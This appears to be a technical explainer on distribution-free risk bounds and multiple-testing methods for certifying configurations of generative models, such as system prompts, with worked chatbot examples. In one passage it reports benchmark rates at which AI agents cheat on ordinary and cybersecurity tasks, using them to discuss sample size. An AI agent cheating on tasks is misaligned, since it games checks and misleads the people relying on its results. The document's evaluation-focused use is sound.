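# Distribution-free upper bounds on risk for choosing among configurations of generative models, and conformal risk control

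## Why the best validation score is not a guarantee

A distribution-free risk bound is an upper limit on how badly a system will perform on future inputs. It can be computed from a finite sample of test cases and holds whatever distribution those cases come from. The technique grew out of the theory of prediction sets. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied it to generative models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, and in particular to choices made after training. A company that deploys a chatbot rarely retrains the underlying model, but it does choose a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each user's message), a decoding temperature (the degree of randomness in the choice of each word), and perhaps a safety-filter threshold or a limit on how long the model may reason before it answers. Developers usually try several settings on held-out queries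 and keep the one that scores best, but the winning score is a poor forecast of how the system will perform in use.

Suppose a company has 20 candidate system prompts for a customer-service chatbot and 1,000 real user queries that were not used to write the prompts. Reviewers score each answer from 0 (fine) to 1 (worst possible). The company will tolerate an average score in use of at most 0.10 (the risk level, α = 0.10), and it wants at most a 5% chance of choosing a prompt that exceeds this limit (the failure probability, δ = 0.05).

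### Loss and risk

A *configuration* is one complete setting of the system, here one of the 20 prompts with everything else unchanged. A *loss* is a bounded score of how bad a single output is. A *risk* is a summary of the losses over the whole population of queries the chatbot might face. The *calibration set* is the sample of n held-out examples, here the 1,000 queries, that the company uses to estimate the risk. The most familiar risk is the average, R(λ) = E[L(λ)], where L(λ) is the loss of prompt λ on a random query. The validation score, R̂(λ), is the average loss over the company's 1,000 queries. The company sees this score but never sees R(λ) itself.

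The same losses can be summarized by different risk measures, and *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) makes this point central to the choice of prompts. Suppose prompt A has a loss of 0.08 on every query, while prompt B has a loss of 0 on 92% of queries and 1 on the other 8%. Their average losses are both 0.08. The value at risk at level 0.90, which is the smallest loss that at least 90% of queries do not exceed, is 0.08 for A and 0 for B, so B looks better. The conditional value at risk at the same level, which is the average loss over the worst 10% of queries, is 0.08 for A and 0.80 for B, so B looks much worse. Zollo and colleagues give the example of an organization that requires at least 92.5% of its chatbot's outputs to have a toxicity score below 0.05, which limits a quantile rather than the average.

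### How the winner's score misleads

Suppose the company scores its 20 prompts on a smaller calibration set of 100 queries, with a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 10%. Each prompt's failure count then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3 across samples. If the prompts' errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 counts averages about 4.8. The company therefore chooses a prompt that, by chance, failed on only 4 or 5% of the calibration queries, and the prompt fails on 10% of queries once deployed.

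With 1,000 queries, the standard deviation falls to just under one percentage point, and the best of the 20 equal prompts will show a failure rate a little above 8%. This error is much smaller, but it can still lead to choosing an unacceptable prompt. If every prompt truly fails on 11% of queries, none is acceptable. A single prompt picked in advance would still have about a 17% chance of showing a failure rate of 10% or less, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent prompts does so is about 97%.

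The best validation score tends to overstate how well the chosen configuration will perform on new data, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. It arises even though nobody trains the model on the held-out queries. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing among prompts resembles tuning the settings of a classical model, because the selection favors prompts that scored well on the sample by chance, even though the weights stay the same. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, attribute the confusion to two different questions that have the same answer when there is no search: which candidate scored best on the sample, and what performance to expect on fresh data from whatever the search returns.

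In practice the company would score all 20 prompts on the same queries, and many prompts tend to fail on the same hard ones. This correlation usually weakens the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models this by splitting the error in a candidate's measured gain into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each one. The shared part cannot affect which candidate wins, so on average only the specific part inflates the winner's measured gain. For K equally good candidates the expected inflation is e·κ, where e is the standard deviation of the specific part and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. If the prompts in the 100-query example share half of their error variance, e drops from 3 points to about 2.1, and the winner appears to fail on roughly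 6% of queries when its true failure rate is 10%.

Real systems can be very similar. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers and found that two of them were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. They offer this as one reason popular benchmarks have stayed useful through years of reuse. Sample size is surely another. They calculate that a test set of 50,000 images is large enough to measure more than 250,000 models, fixed in advance, to within one percentage point each with 95% probability. A company with 1,000 queries cannot measure that many configurations so precisely, and its configurations are not always similar. For example, a prompt that makes the chatbot too cautious and one that makes it too lax fail on opposite queries, which makes their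 scores less correlated.

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping each rewrite that scored better on a fixed selection set. The final score on that set overstated accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Reusing the same items over many rounds is a more severe case than choosing once among 20 finished prompts, so the figures do not transfer directly.

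Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, studied a choice closer to the company's. Over 100 random splits of the data, they picked the image classifier with the lowest calibration error out of 12 configurations, and their pick exceeded a 20% error limit in 53% of the splits. In a wireless-scheduling problem with 256 configurations and a limit on average delay, the same rule failed in 66% of splits. Learn then Test, a method that certifies a configuration only on strong statistical evidence, failed in 3% of splits for image classification and in none for wireless scheduling. The contrast depends on the amount of data. In one classification run with 10,000 calibration images, the configuration with the lowest error was comfortably within the limit and Learn then Test selected it too, so the 53% presumably reflects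 much smaller calibration sets.

Scoring the winner again on queries that played no part in the selection removes the bias but not the noise. When Hu and Tang re-scored the starting and final instructions on 64 held-out items, the estimated gains were right on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A limit that the company can rely on has to account for both the noise and the selection.

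### What "distribution-free" covers

A result is *distribution-free* if it is valid for every data distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) contrasts this with most of nonparametric statistics, which doesn't assume a normal distribution or another parametric family but still tends to assume something about the distribution, such as that it is smooth. Distribution-free guarantees hold whether the company's losses are nearly all 0 with a few 1s, form two humps, or follow no named pattern, and whether the model is good or bad. The guarantees discussed here are also finite-sample results, so they hold at n = 1,000 and not only in the limit as n grows.

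Several assumptions remain, and they carry much of the weight:

- **Sampling.** The usual requirement is that the calibration queries and the future queries are independent draws from one distribution ("i.i.d."). If the 1,000 queries came from 50 talkative customers, 20 each, the company would have far less information than the number 1,000 suggests. Some results need only *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the examples stays the same when someone reorders them. Independent draws are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool.
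- **A bounded loss.** If one query in a million could cost 10 million units, that query alone would add 10 to the average loss, and a sample of 1,000 would almost never contain it. A ceiling on the loss limits what the sample can miss.
- **The same system.** Zollo and colleagues note that their method works on a proprietary model behind an interface, on condition that nobody changes the model without the user's knowledge. A silent update after calibration leaves the company with a bound on a chatbot it no longer runs.
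- **Candidates that do not depend on the calibration data.** Mania and colleagues give the error of the best-known bounds as of order √(log k / n) for k models chosen in advance, and as much as √(k / n) when an analyst picks each model after seeing earlier scores. For 20 prompts and 1,000 queries, leaving constants aside, that is 0.05 against 0.14.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Let λ̂ be the prompt that some procedure selects after looking at the calibration set. A *high-probability guarantee* has the form

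P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over draws of the calibration set. In the example, at least 95% of the calibration sets that the company might have drawn lead to a prompt whose true average loss is at most 0.10. Another common name for this form is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, as *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes.

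A *guarantee in expectation* has the form

E[ Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ] ≤ α,

where Lₙ₊₁ is the loss on the next query after the n calibration queries. The average here runs over the next query and over calibration sets as well. An unlucky calibration set may lead to a risk above α, provided that luckier ones make up for it.

The difference matters because a user normally calibrates once and then deploys, as Colombo points out in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026). In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues report an experiment with the same numbers as the company's, n = 1,000 and α = 0.10. They set a threshold for marking tumor pixels in medical images, with the share of missed tumor pixels as the loss, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average risk was 0.0987, below the 0.10 limit that the guarantee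 in expectation sets. The standard deviation across splits was 0.0114, so many individual calibrations must have ended above 0.10. Part of that spread is noise from measuring the risk on only 781 images.

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers meant to contain the true one. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that, with i.i.d. data and no tied scores, the true coverage after one calibration follows a Beta distribution, so its spread across calibrations is known exactly. With n = 1,000 and a 10% target error rate, the true error rate has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. It exceeds 10% after roughly 48% of calibrations and 12% after about 2%. A user who wants 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 10% can set the target at about 8.5%.

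A bound on the average risk and a high-probability bound each imply only a weaker form of the other. If the average risk is at most 0.10, the risk reaches 0.20 in no more than half of all calibrations, which is of little use as a guarantee. If the risk is at most 0.10 in 95% of calibrations, the loss can be as high as 1 in the other 5%, so the expected loss could be as high as 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145.

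The two kinds of guarantee also rest on different assumptions. Conformal guarantees in expectation need only exchangeability, but high-probability guarantees generally need independence. Suppose a fixed pool of 1,001 queries is put in random order. The sequence is exchangeable, yet the first 1,000 queries determine the last. If the loss is 0 or 1, the risk given the calibration set is also 0 or 1, so a procedure with an expected loss of 0.10 has a risk of 1 on 10% of draws, twice what δ = 0.05 permits. A single product can need both kinds of guarantee. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, controls hallucinations in expectation with a single threshold and uses Learn then Test for omissions, where the setting has two dimensions.

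The high-probability form is more natural for the company because it concerns the prompt that this one calibration selects. Farzaneh and Simeone stress that this guarantee does not make the chosen configuration optimal, rule out individual failures or ensure equal performance under all conditions. It also covers only the procedure for which it was proved. In an exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a user builds valid prediction sets from each of two models, then keeps the model with the lower error on the same calibration data. The coverage guarantee no longer holds after this selection, although it held for each model separately.

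### Where the methods come from

The idea goes back to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which Samuel Wilks designed to contain a chosen fraction of a population. In the late 1990s Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction, which attaches prediction sets to any predictive model. Risk-controlling prediction sets then extended the guarantee from missed answers to other kinds of error, but only where a single threshold controls the output and the risk moves in one direction as the threshold rises. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2021) removed that restriction by treating each configuration as a hypothesis to test. Conformal risk control, introduced in 2022, guarantees a bound on the expected loss, again for a single threshold and a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more conservative.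 In 2023 Zollo and colleagues applied the high-probability bounds to choosing prompts for language models, which is almost exactly the company's problem.

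## Upper bounds on the average loss of one configuration

Suppose the company settles on one prompt before it looks at the calibration set, and the prompt then fails on 60 of the 1,000 queries. The validation score is R̂ = 0.06. The company now needs an upper bound R⁺, computed from the 1,000 losses, that satisfies P(R ≤ R⁺) ≥ 1 − δ. If R⁺ is at most 0.10, the prompt is acceptable. Several formulas provide such a bound, and for these data they range from 0.099 down to 0.074. (Picking the best of 20 prompts on the same queries calls for a further correction, which the next section covers.)

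### Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest bound uses only the fact that every loss lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma states that for such a loss L with mean R, and any number η, E[exp(η(R − L))] ≤ exp(η²/8). With n independent losses the expectations multiply, so E[exp(ηn(R − R̂))] ≤ exp(nη²/8). Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Applied here, for any positive η and t, it gives

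P( R − R̂ ≥ t ) ≤ exp( nη²/8 − ηnt ).

The right-hand side is smallest at η = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t produces the bound:

R⁺ = R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.0387, so R⁺ = 0.0987. The prompt passes, but only just.

The same inequality yields a p-value for the hypothesis that the prompt is unacceptable, R > α. A p-value is valid if, whenever the hypothesis is true, the chance of a value of u or less is at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. Farzaneh and Simeone prove that

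p = exp( −2n·(α − R̂)² ), with p = 1 if R̂ ≥ α,

has this property. In the example p = exp(−3.2) ≈ 0.041. Since p ≤ δ exactly when R⁺ ≤ α, the bound and the test always agree on whether a prompt passes. This holds generally: Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, show how to turn any bound on the chance of an unusually low sample mean into an upper bound on the risk.

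Hoeffding's margin is wide because it allows for the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4 and occurs when half of the outputs fail completely. A prompt that fails on 6% of queries has a variance of only about 0.056.

### The exact bound for pass/fail losses

When every loss is 0 or 1, the number of failures k in n independent queries follows a binomial distribution, so the company can compute the relevant probabilities directly. The upper bound is the largest R for which a binomial count with n trials and success probability R is k or lower with probability at least δ:

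R⁺ = max{ R : P( Bin(n, R) ≤ k ) ≥ δ }.

This is the one-sided version of an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The matching p-value for the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α is P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ). Computing it at α is enough to cover every higher risk, because a count of k or less becomes less likely as the risk rises.

For 60 failures in 1,000, the exact bound is 0.074. The p-value is about 0.000004, roughly 9,000 times smaller than Hoeffding's. A gap of 0.025 between two upper bounds can therefore correspond to a very large difference in the strength of the evidence, which matters when many prompts share one failure probability. With α = 0.10, the exact test also accepts prompts with up to 84 failures, compared with 61 for Hoeffding's.

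### Graded losses

If the reviewers give partial scores, the total loss may still be 60, but it is no longer a binomial count. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, which is valid for any loss between 0 and 1:

p = min{ exp( −n·h(min(R̂, α), α) ), e·P( Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉ ) },

where h(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), e ≈ 2.718, and ⌈nR̂⌉ is the total loss rounded up to a whole number.

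The exponential term comes from a sharper inequality in Hoeffding's 1963 paper. The familiar version follows from it because h(a, b) is at least 2(a − b)². The binomial term comes from an inequality of Bentkus, which implies that pass/fail losses are the worst case up to a factor of e. With a total loss of 60, the exponential term is 0.000036 and the binomial term is 0.000012. The p-value is the smaller of the two, and the corresponding upper bound is 0.078.

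The binomial term is usually smaller at the values of δ people use, but rounding can make it larger when the total loss is tiny. For a total loss of 0.1 over 100 queries and α = 0.05, the binomial term rounds the total up to 1 and equals 0.10, while the exponential term equals 0.01.

### Bounds that adapt to the variance

The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound depends on the losses only through their mean. If every answer had a loss of exactly 0.06, the bound would still be 0.078, even though the true risk would probably be very close to 0.06.

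Bernstein's inequality replaces the worst-case variance with the true one, σ², and bounds P(R − R̂ ≥ t) by exp(−nt²/(2σ² + 2t/3)). The company does not know σ². Farzaneh and Simeone suggest inserting the worst case, 1/4, and describe the result as a refinement of Hoeffding's bound. It is in fact slightly weaker, since the denominator becomes 1/2 + 2t/3, where Hoeffding's inequality has 1/2. A real gain requires estimating the variance and allowing for the error in the estimate. The empirical Bernstein bound does so:

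R⁺ = R̂ + σ̂·√( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the last term alone is 0.0086, however uniform the losses are.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a tighter bound. Its method can be described in terms of a gambler who doubts that the risk is as high as some value R. She starts with a capital of 1 and goes through the losses one at a time. Before seeing loss Lᵢ, she chooses a stake νᵢ between 0 and 1, using only the earlier losses. Her capital is then multiplied by 1 − νᵢ(Lᵢ − R), so it grows when the loss is below R and shrinks when it is above.

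If R is the true risk, each multiplier has an expected value of 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. She can therefore reject R at the 5% level if her capital grows from 1 to 20. She plays the game for every candidate R at once, and the upper bound is the smallest R for which her capital ever exceeds 1/δ. This works because her capital is larger for larger R.

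The choice of stakes affects the width of the bound but not its validity. Bates and colleagues use

νᵢ = min{ 1, √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n·σ̂²ᵢ₋₁) ) },

where σ̂²ᵢ₋₁ is a running estimate of the variance, so stakes rise when the losses vary little. Suppose every loss is 0.06 and the gambler bets against R = 0.10 at full stake. Her capital grows by 4% per query and passes 20 after 77 queries. (The formula starts with smaller stakes, so it takes a little longer.) Hoeffding's inequality needs 937 queries to rule out the same value.

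*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of betting. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas explain that the multipliers in these older methods can have an expected value below 1, so the gambler plays at unfavorable odds and gathers evidence more slowly. The betting bound depends on the order of the losses, so the company should fix the order before it sees any scores.

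The table compares the bounds at δ = 0.05 for two sets of 1,000 losses, each with an average of 0.06. The betting figures are approximate because the betting bound depends on the order of the losses.

| Method | 60 failures, pass/fail | Graded losses, standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.089 | 0.073 |
| Betting | about 0.08 | about 0.064 |
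| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Exact binomial | 0.074 | does not apply |

Bates and colleagues compared all of these except the exact binomial bound in simulations with a million repetitions per setting, true means of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and samples of 100 to 10,000. The betting bound was the tightest for every graded distribution they tried. For pass/fail losses it performed about as well as Hoeffding-Bentkus, though Hoeffding-Bentkus was more often tighter when the mean or δ was small. They recommend the exact binomial bound for pass/fail losses and the betting bound for all other losses.

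They also tested the textbook formula based on the normal distribution, R̂ + 1.645·σ̂/√n when δ = 0.05. It gives 0.072 for the company's 60 failures, lower than any bound in the pass/fail column, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as n grows. In some of the simulated settings it covered the true mean less often than the required 1 − δ, especially when the mean was small, as it would be for a chatbot that performs well.

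These methods require a loss that is bounded above. Bates and colleagues show that for nonnegative, unbounded losses, any upper bound valid for every distribution with a finite mean must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

### How the margin shrinks with more data

Hoeffding's margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many queries. The exact binomial margin shrinks at nearly the same rate. For an observed failure rate of 6% and δ = 0.05:

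| Queries | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.182 | 0.115 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| 4,000 | 0.079 | 0.067 |
| 16,000 | 0.070 | 0.063 |

With 1,000 queries, switching from Hoeffding's bound to the exact bound lowers the upper limit on the average loss more than keeping Hoeffding's bound and increasing the sample to 4,000 queries. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% multiplies Hoeffding's margin by only about 1.5, because the margin depends on δ through a logarithm.

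As a rule of thumb, Bates and colleagues consider a calibration set large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk. Based on their simulations, they suggest about 1,000 examples for a risk near 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. These figures are too low for pass/fail losses. By the normal approximation, with δ = 0.10 as in their main plots, getting within 10% takes around 16,000 examples for a failure rate of 1% and around 160,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

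### What counts as one observation

In all these formulas, n is the number of independent draws from the population of queries, not the number of outputs scored. Suppose the company had collected only 200 queries, generated five answers to each and found 60 failures among the 1,000 answers. If the five answers to a query always succeed or fail together, the data amount to 12 failures in 200, and the exact bound is 0.095 instead of the 0.074 that would hold for 1,000 independent answers.

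The losses of different answers to the same query are usually partly correlated. If the correlation between any two is ρ, m answers to each of n queries estimate the average loss about as precisely as nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers. With ρ = 0.5, five answers to each of 200 queries give about the same precision as 333 independent answers. Even an unlimited number of answers to those 200 queries would be equivalent to only 400, because repetition averages out the randomness of decoding but not the randomness of which queries were sampled.

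The betting argument fails if the company counts all 1,000 answers. The game is fair only if each loss has expected value R given the losses before it, but after one answer to a query fails, the next answer to the same query is more likely than average to fail.

The remedy is to average the losses within each query and treat the 200 averages as the data. Each average lies between 0 and 1 and has mean R, so the Hoeffding-Bentkus and betting bounds both apply with n = 200. Averaging the repeated losses also reduces the variance, which tightens the betting bound.

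The same reasoning applies to the earlier case of 50 talkative customers. With n = 50, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound would be about 0.17, and the prompt would fail. If customers sent different numbers of queries, averaging by customer would also change the risk being bounded from the risk for the average query to the risk for the average customer.

Published evaluations often do not specify the unit. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a score for how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and describes the design as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times.

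If each scenario has a single variant, there are 125 runs per model, and 0.8% is one run. This total is an assumption and cannot hold for every model, because Faisal also reports a score of 62.8%, which is not a whole number of runs out of 125. Under this assumption, the 95% upper bounds below use the exact binomial for runs and Hoeffding-Bentkus for the other units. The last row also relies on the assumption that the average over environments equals the published score.

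| Unit of observation | n | GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 125 | 3.7% | 13% |
| Scenario | 25 | 14% | 27% |
| Environment | 11 | 27% | 41% |

The right row depends on the question. For the rate at which an agent would cheat if Gray Swan reran these same 25 scenarios, the run is a reasonable unit, since only the agent's behavior would vary by chance. For the rate on new tasks of the same kind, the unit is the scenario, or the environment if scenarios that share one tend to provoke the same behavior. Even those rows treat the scenarios as a random sample of tasks, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them, so applying the results to the tasks that users actually assign rests on judgment.

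A large total number of attempts can also combine many configurations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts at cybersecurity tasks and found that stricter instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The attempts came from 22 models, each given 23 tasks under three different prompts, so n is 23 for someone deciding whether to deploy one of those models with one of those prompts.

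## Choosing among many configurations by hypothesis testing

The bounds so far apply to one prompt picked in advance. Suppose the company instead tests all 20 prompts on the same 1,000 queries, every prompt has a true risk just above 0.10, and the prompts' errors are independent. A test that wrongly passes each prompt with 5% probability will pass at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Learn then Test, the method Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced, lowers this probability to 5%.

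### The procedure and its guarantee

The method has five steps:

1. Write down a finite list of candidates, λ₁ to λ_K, without using the calibration set.
2. For each candidate, state the null hypothesis Hⱼ: R(λⱼ) > α, which says that the candidate is unacceptable.
3. Compute a valid p-value pⱼ for each hypothesis from the calibration losses, with any of the formulas in the previous section.
4. Apply a multiple-testing procedure that controls the *family-wise error rate* at δ. This means that the probability of rejecting even one true null hypothesis is at most δ. The candidates whose hypotheses the procedure rejects form the certified set, Λ̂.
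5. Deploy any member of Λ̂. If Λ̂ is empty, deploy none of the candidates.

The theorem states that

P( R(λ) ≤ α for every λ in Λ̂ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

To prove this, suppose Λ̂ contains a candidate λⱼ with R(λⱼ) > α. Then Hⱼ is true and the procedure has rejected it, which is a family-wise error. Step 4 limits the probability of such an error to δ. If Λ̂ is empty, the statement holds trivially.

The theorem covers all members of Λ̂ at once, so the company can choose among them however it likes. It can measure cost or helpfulness on the same 1,000 queries and deploy the certified prompt that does best. For at least 95% of calibration sets, every certified prompt is acceptable, including the chosen one.

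The theorem does not cover the second score, which remains subject to the winner's curse. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) study language models whose system prompts instruct them to act as security filters. They certify prompts by the share of attacks that the filter misses, then choose the certified prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs. They prove that, with N prompts and b harmless examples, the chosen prompt's true pass rate is within √(2 ln(2N/δ′)/b) of the best certified prompt's, with probability at least 1 − δ′. For 20 prompts, 1,000 harmless examples and δ′ = 0.05, that margin is 0.12, so the guarantee on usefulness is much looser than the one on risk.

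### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to carry out step 4 is to certify λⱼ if pⱼ ≤ δ/K. Each unacceptable candidate then passes with probability at most δ/K. There are at most K of them, so the probability that any of them passes is at most K × δ/K = δ. Adding the probabilities gives a valid bound even without independence, which matters here because we test all the prompts on the same queries.

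With 20 prompts, each p-value must be at most 0.0025. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the highest average loss that passes falls from 0.061 to 0.045, so a prompt with 60 failures in 1,000 no longer qualifies. It still passes the exact binomial test easily, because the upper bound on its risk rises only from 0.074 to about 0.084.

The table shows the largest number of failures in 1,000 queries with which a prompt passes, for α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

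| Candidates | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 84 |
| 20 | 45 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 64 |

The exact test with 1,000 candidates is more lenient than Hoeffding's test with one. A company that finds the Bonferroni correction too strict should therefore check how it computes its p-values before it shortens its list of candidates.

Bonferroni is conservative when many prompts fail on the same queries, because the true family-wise error rate is then well below δ. Holm's procedure, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) offers as an alternative, is somewhat less conservative. It compares the smallest p-value with δ/K, the next smallest with δ/(K − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Holm's procedure never certifies fewer candidates than Bonferroni, but it certifies none when Bonferroni certifies none, because both compare the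 smallest p-value with δ/K.

### Fixed-sequence testing

If the company can guess in advance which prompts are safest, it doesn't need to divide δ at all:

1. Put the candidates in order, from most to least likely to be acceptable, without using the calibration set.
2. Test the first candidate at the full level δ.
3. If it passes, certify it and test the next one, also at level δ.
4. Stop at the first failure.

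This procedure controls the family-wise error rate because it can certify an unacceptable candidate only if it also certifies the first unacceptable candidate in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

Suppose the first four prompts have average losses of 0.040, 0.055, 0.063 and 0.050. With Hoeffding's inequality the limit stays at 0.061, so the company certifies the first two prompts and stops at the third. The fourth would have passed, but testing has already stopped. Bonferroni with 20 prompts would certify only the first. If the prompt with a loss of 0.063 had come first, fixed-sequence testing would have certified nothing, while Bonferroni would still have certified the prompt with a loss of 0.040.

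The procedure works best when candidates have a natural order from cautious to risky. In the study of code generation, a model can delete doubtful parts of a program, so testing can start from the setting that deletes everything, which has no risk. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) scans a grid of 200 thresholds at the full level δ, whereas Bonferroni would test each at δ/200. The guarantee still holds if the risk moves up and down along the sequence, but the procedure may then stop before it reaches a good candidate.

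*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses hypothesis testing to choose how much of a language model's cache to discard. The cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and discarding part of it saves memory. A request counts as a failure if its score drops by more than 0.10 compared with keeping the full cache, and the allowed failure rate is 5%. For each of four discarding methods, testing started with 80% of the cache kept and went down in steps of five percentage points. With 1,200 calibration requests and δ = 0.05, a setting passes with at most 47 failures, whereas simply comparing the observed rate with 5% would allow 60. On one benchmark with a Llama model, testing stopped for all four methods at a setting with 48 to 58 failures, which the simple comparison would have accepted.

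On a harder benchmark, one method failed on 135 of 1,300 requests at the first setting, so the procedure fell back to the full cache. Settings between 80% and 100% might have passed, but they were not on the list.

The failure probability δ applies to each method's sequence separately. A user who runs all four methods and deploys the one that saves the most memory has made another selection, which needs its own correction. Testing each sequence at δ/4 is enough, and lowers the cutoff from 47 failures to 43. The setting that DefensiveKV reached, which keeps 40% of the cache, had 44 failures and would no longer pass. Dividing δ in the same way also lets a user start at several points along a single sequence, which helps when the location of the good candidates is unknown.

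Fixed-sequence testing is sometimes only modestly better than Bonferroni. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose among 1,001 thresholds for labeling the objects in photographs, with a 50% limit on the average share of wrong labels. The median photograph received 6 labels under fixed-sequence testing and 5 under Bonferroni.

### Sequential graphical testing

Bonferroni gives every candidate an equal share of δ, and fixed-sequence testing gives all of it to one candidate at a time. Sequential graphical testing allows any arrangement in between:

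1. Give each candidate i a share δᵢ, with the shares adding up to δ. Draw arrows between candidates, with weights gᵢⱼ that add up to at most 1 over the arrows leaving any one candidate.
2. Find a candidate with pᵢ ≤ δᵢ and certify it. If there is none, stop.
3. Pass its share along the arrows, so that the share of each remaining candidate j grows by δᵢ·gᵢⱼ.
4. Remove candidate i and reconnect the arrows that ran through it. The new weight from k to j is (gₖⱼ + gₖᵢ·gᵢⱼ) / (1 − gₖᵢ·gᵢₖ). Return to step 2.

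Suppose prompts A, B and C have p-values of 0.010, 0.018 and 0.045. The company gives A a share of 0.03, B a share of 0.02 and C nothing, and draws arrows of weight 1 from A to B and from B to C. Prompt A passes, so its 0.03 moves to B, which now has 0.05. B passes, so the 0.05 moves to C, which also passes. Bonferroni would test each prompt at 0.0167 and certify only A. If A's p-value were 0.20, a fixed sequence starting with A would certify nothing, but in the graph B would still pass on its own share of 0.02.

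Graphs are useful when a configuration has several settings. A company choosing both a prompt and a temperature could divide δ equally among the prompts at the lowest temperature. When a prompt passes, its share of δ moves to the same prompt at the next temperature up. Angelopoulos and colleagues used graphs to search about a million pairs of thresholds for an image classifier that had to meet two limits. With δ = 0.10, the selected pair broke a limit in 10% of runs, the most that δ allows.

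### What the company must fix in advance

The company must choose both the list of prompts and the testing order without using the calibration data. If it sorts its prompts by their calibration p-values and then applies fixed-sequence testing in that order, it will certify every prompt with a p-value of at most 0.05, as if it had made no correction, and the error probability is again 64%. Dropping the ten prompts with the worst calibration scores and applying Bonferroni to the other ten is also invalid. K is still 20, because all 20 prompts had a chance to score well by luck.

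Rewriting prompts after seeing the scores can do far more damage. Suppose a prompt fails on 110 of the 1,000 queries, and an engineer adds an instruction to handle each one. The new prompt might not fail on any of the 1,000, which gives an exact p-value of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, but it might still fail on new queries as often as before. Counting it as a 21st candidate doesn't help, because the p-value is no longer valid. As Jawad and colleagues explain, rewriting in response to test results makes the hypotheses depend on the calibration data.

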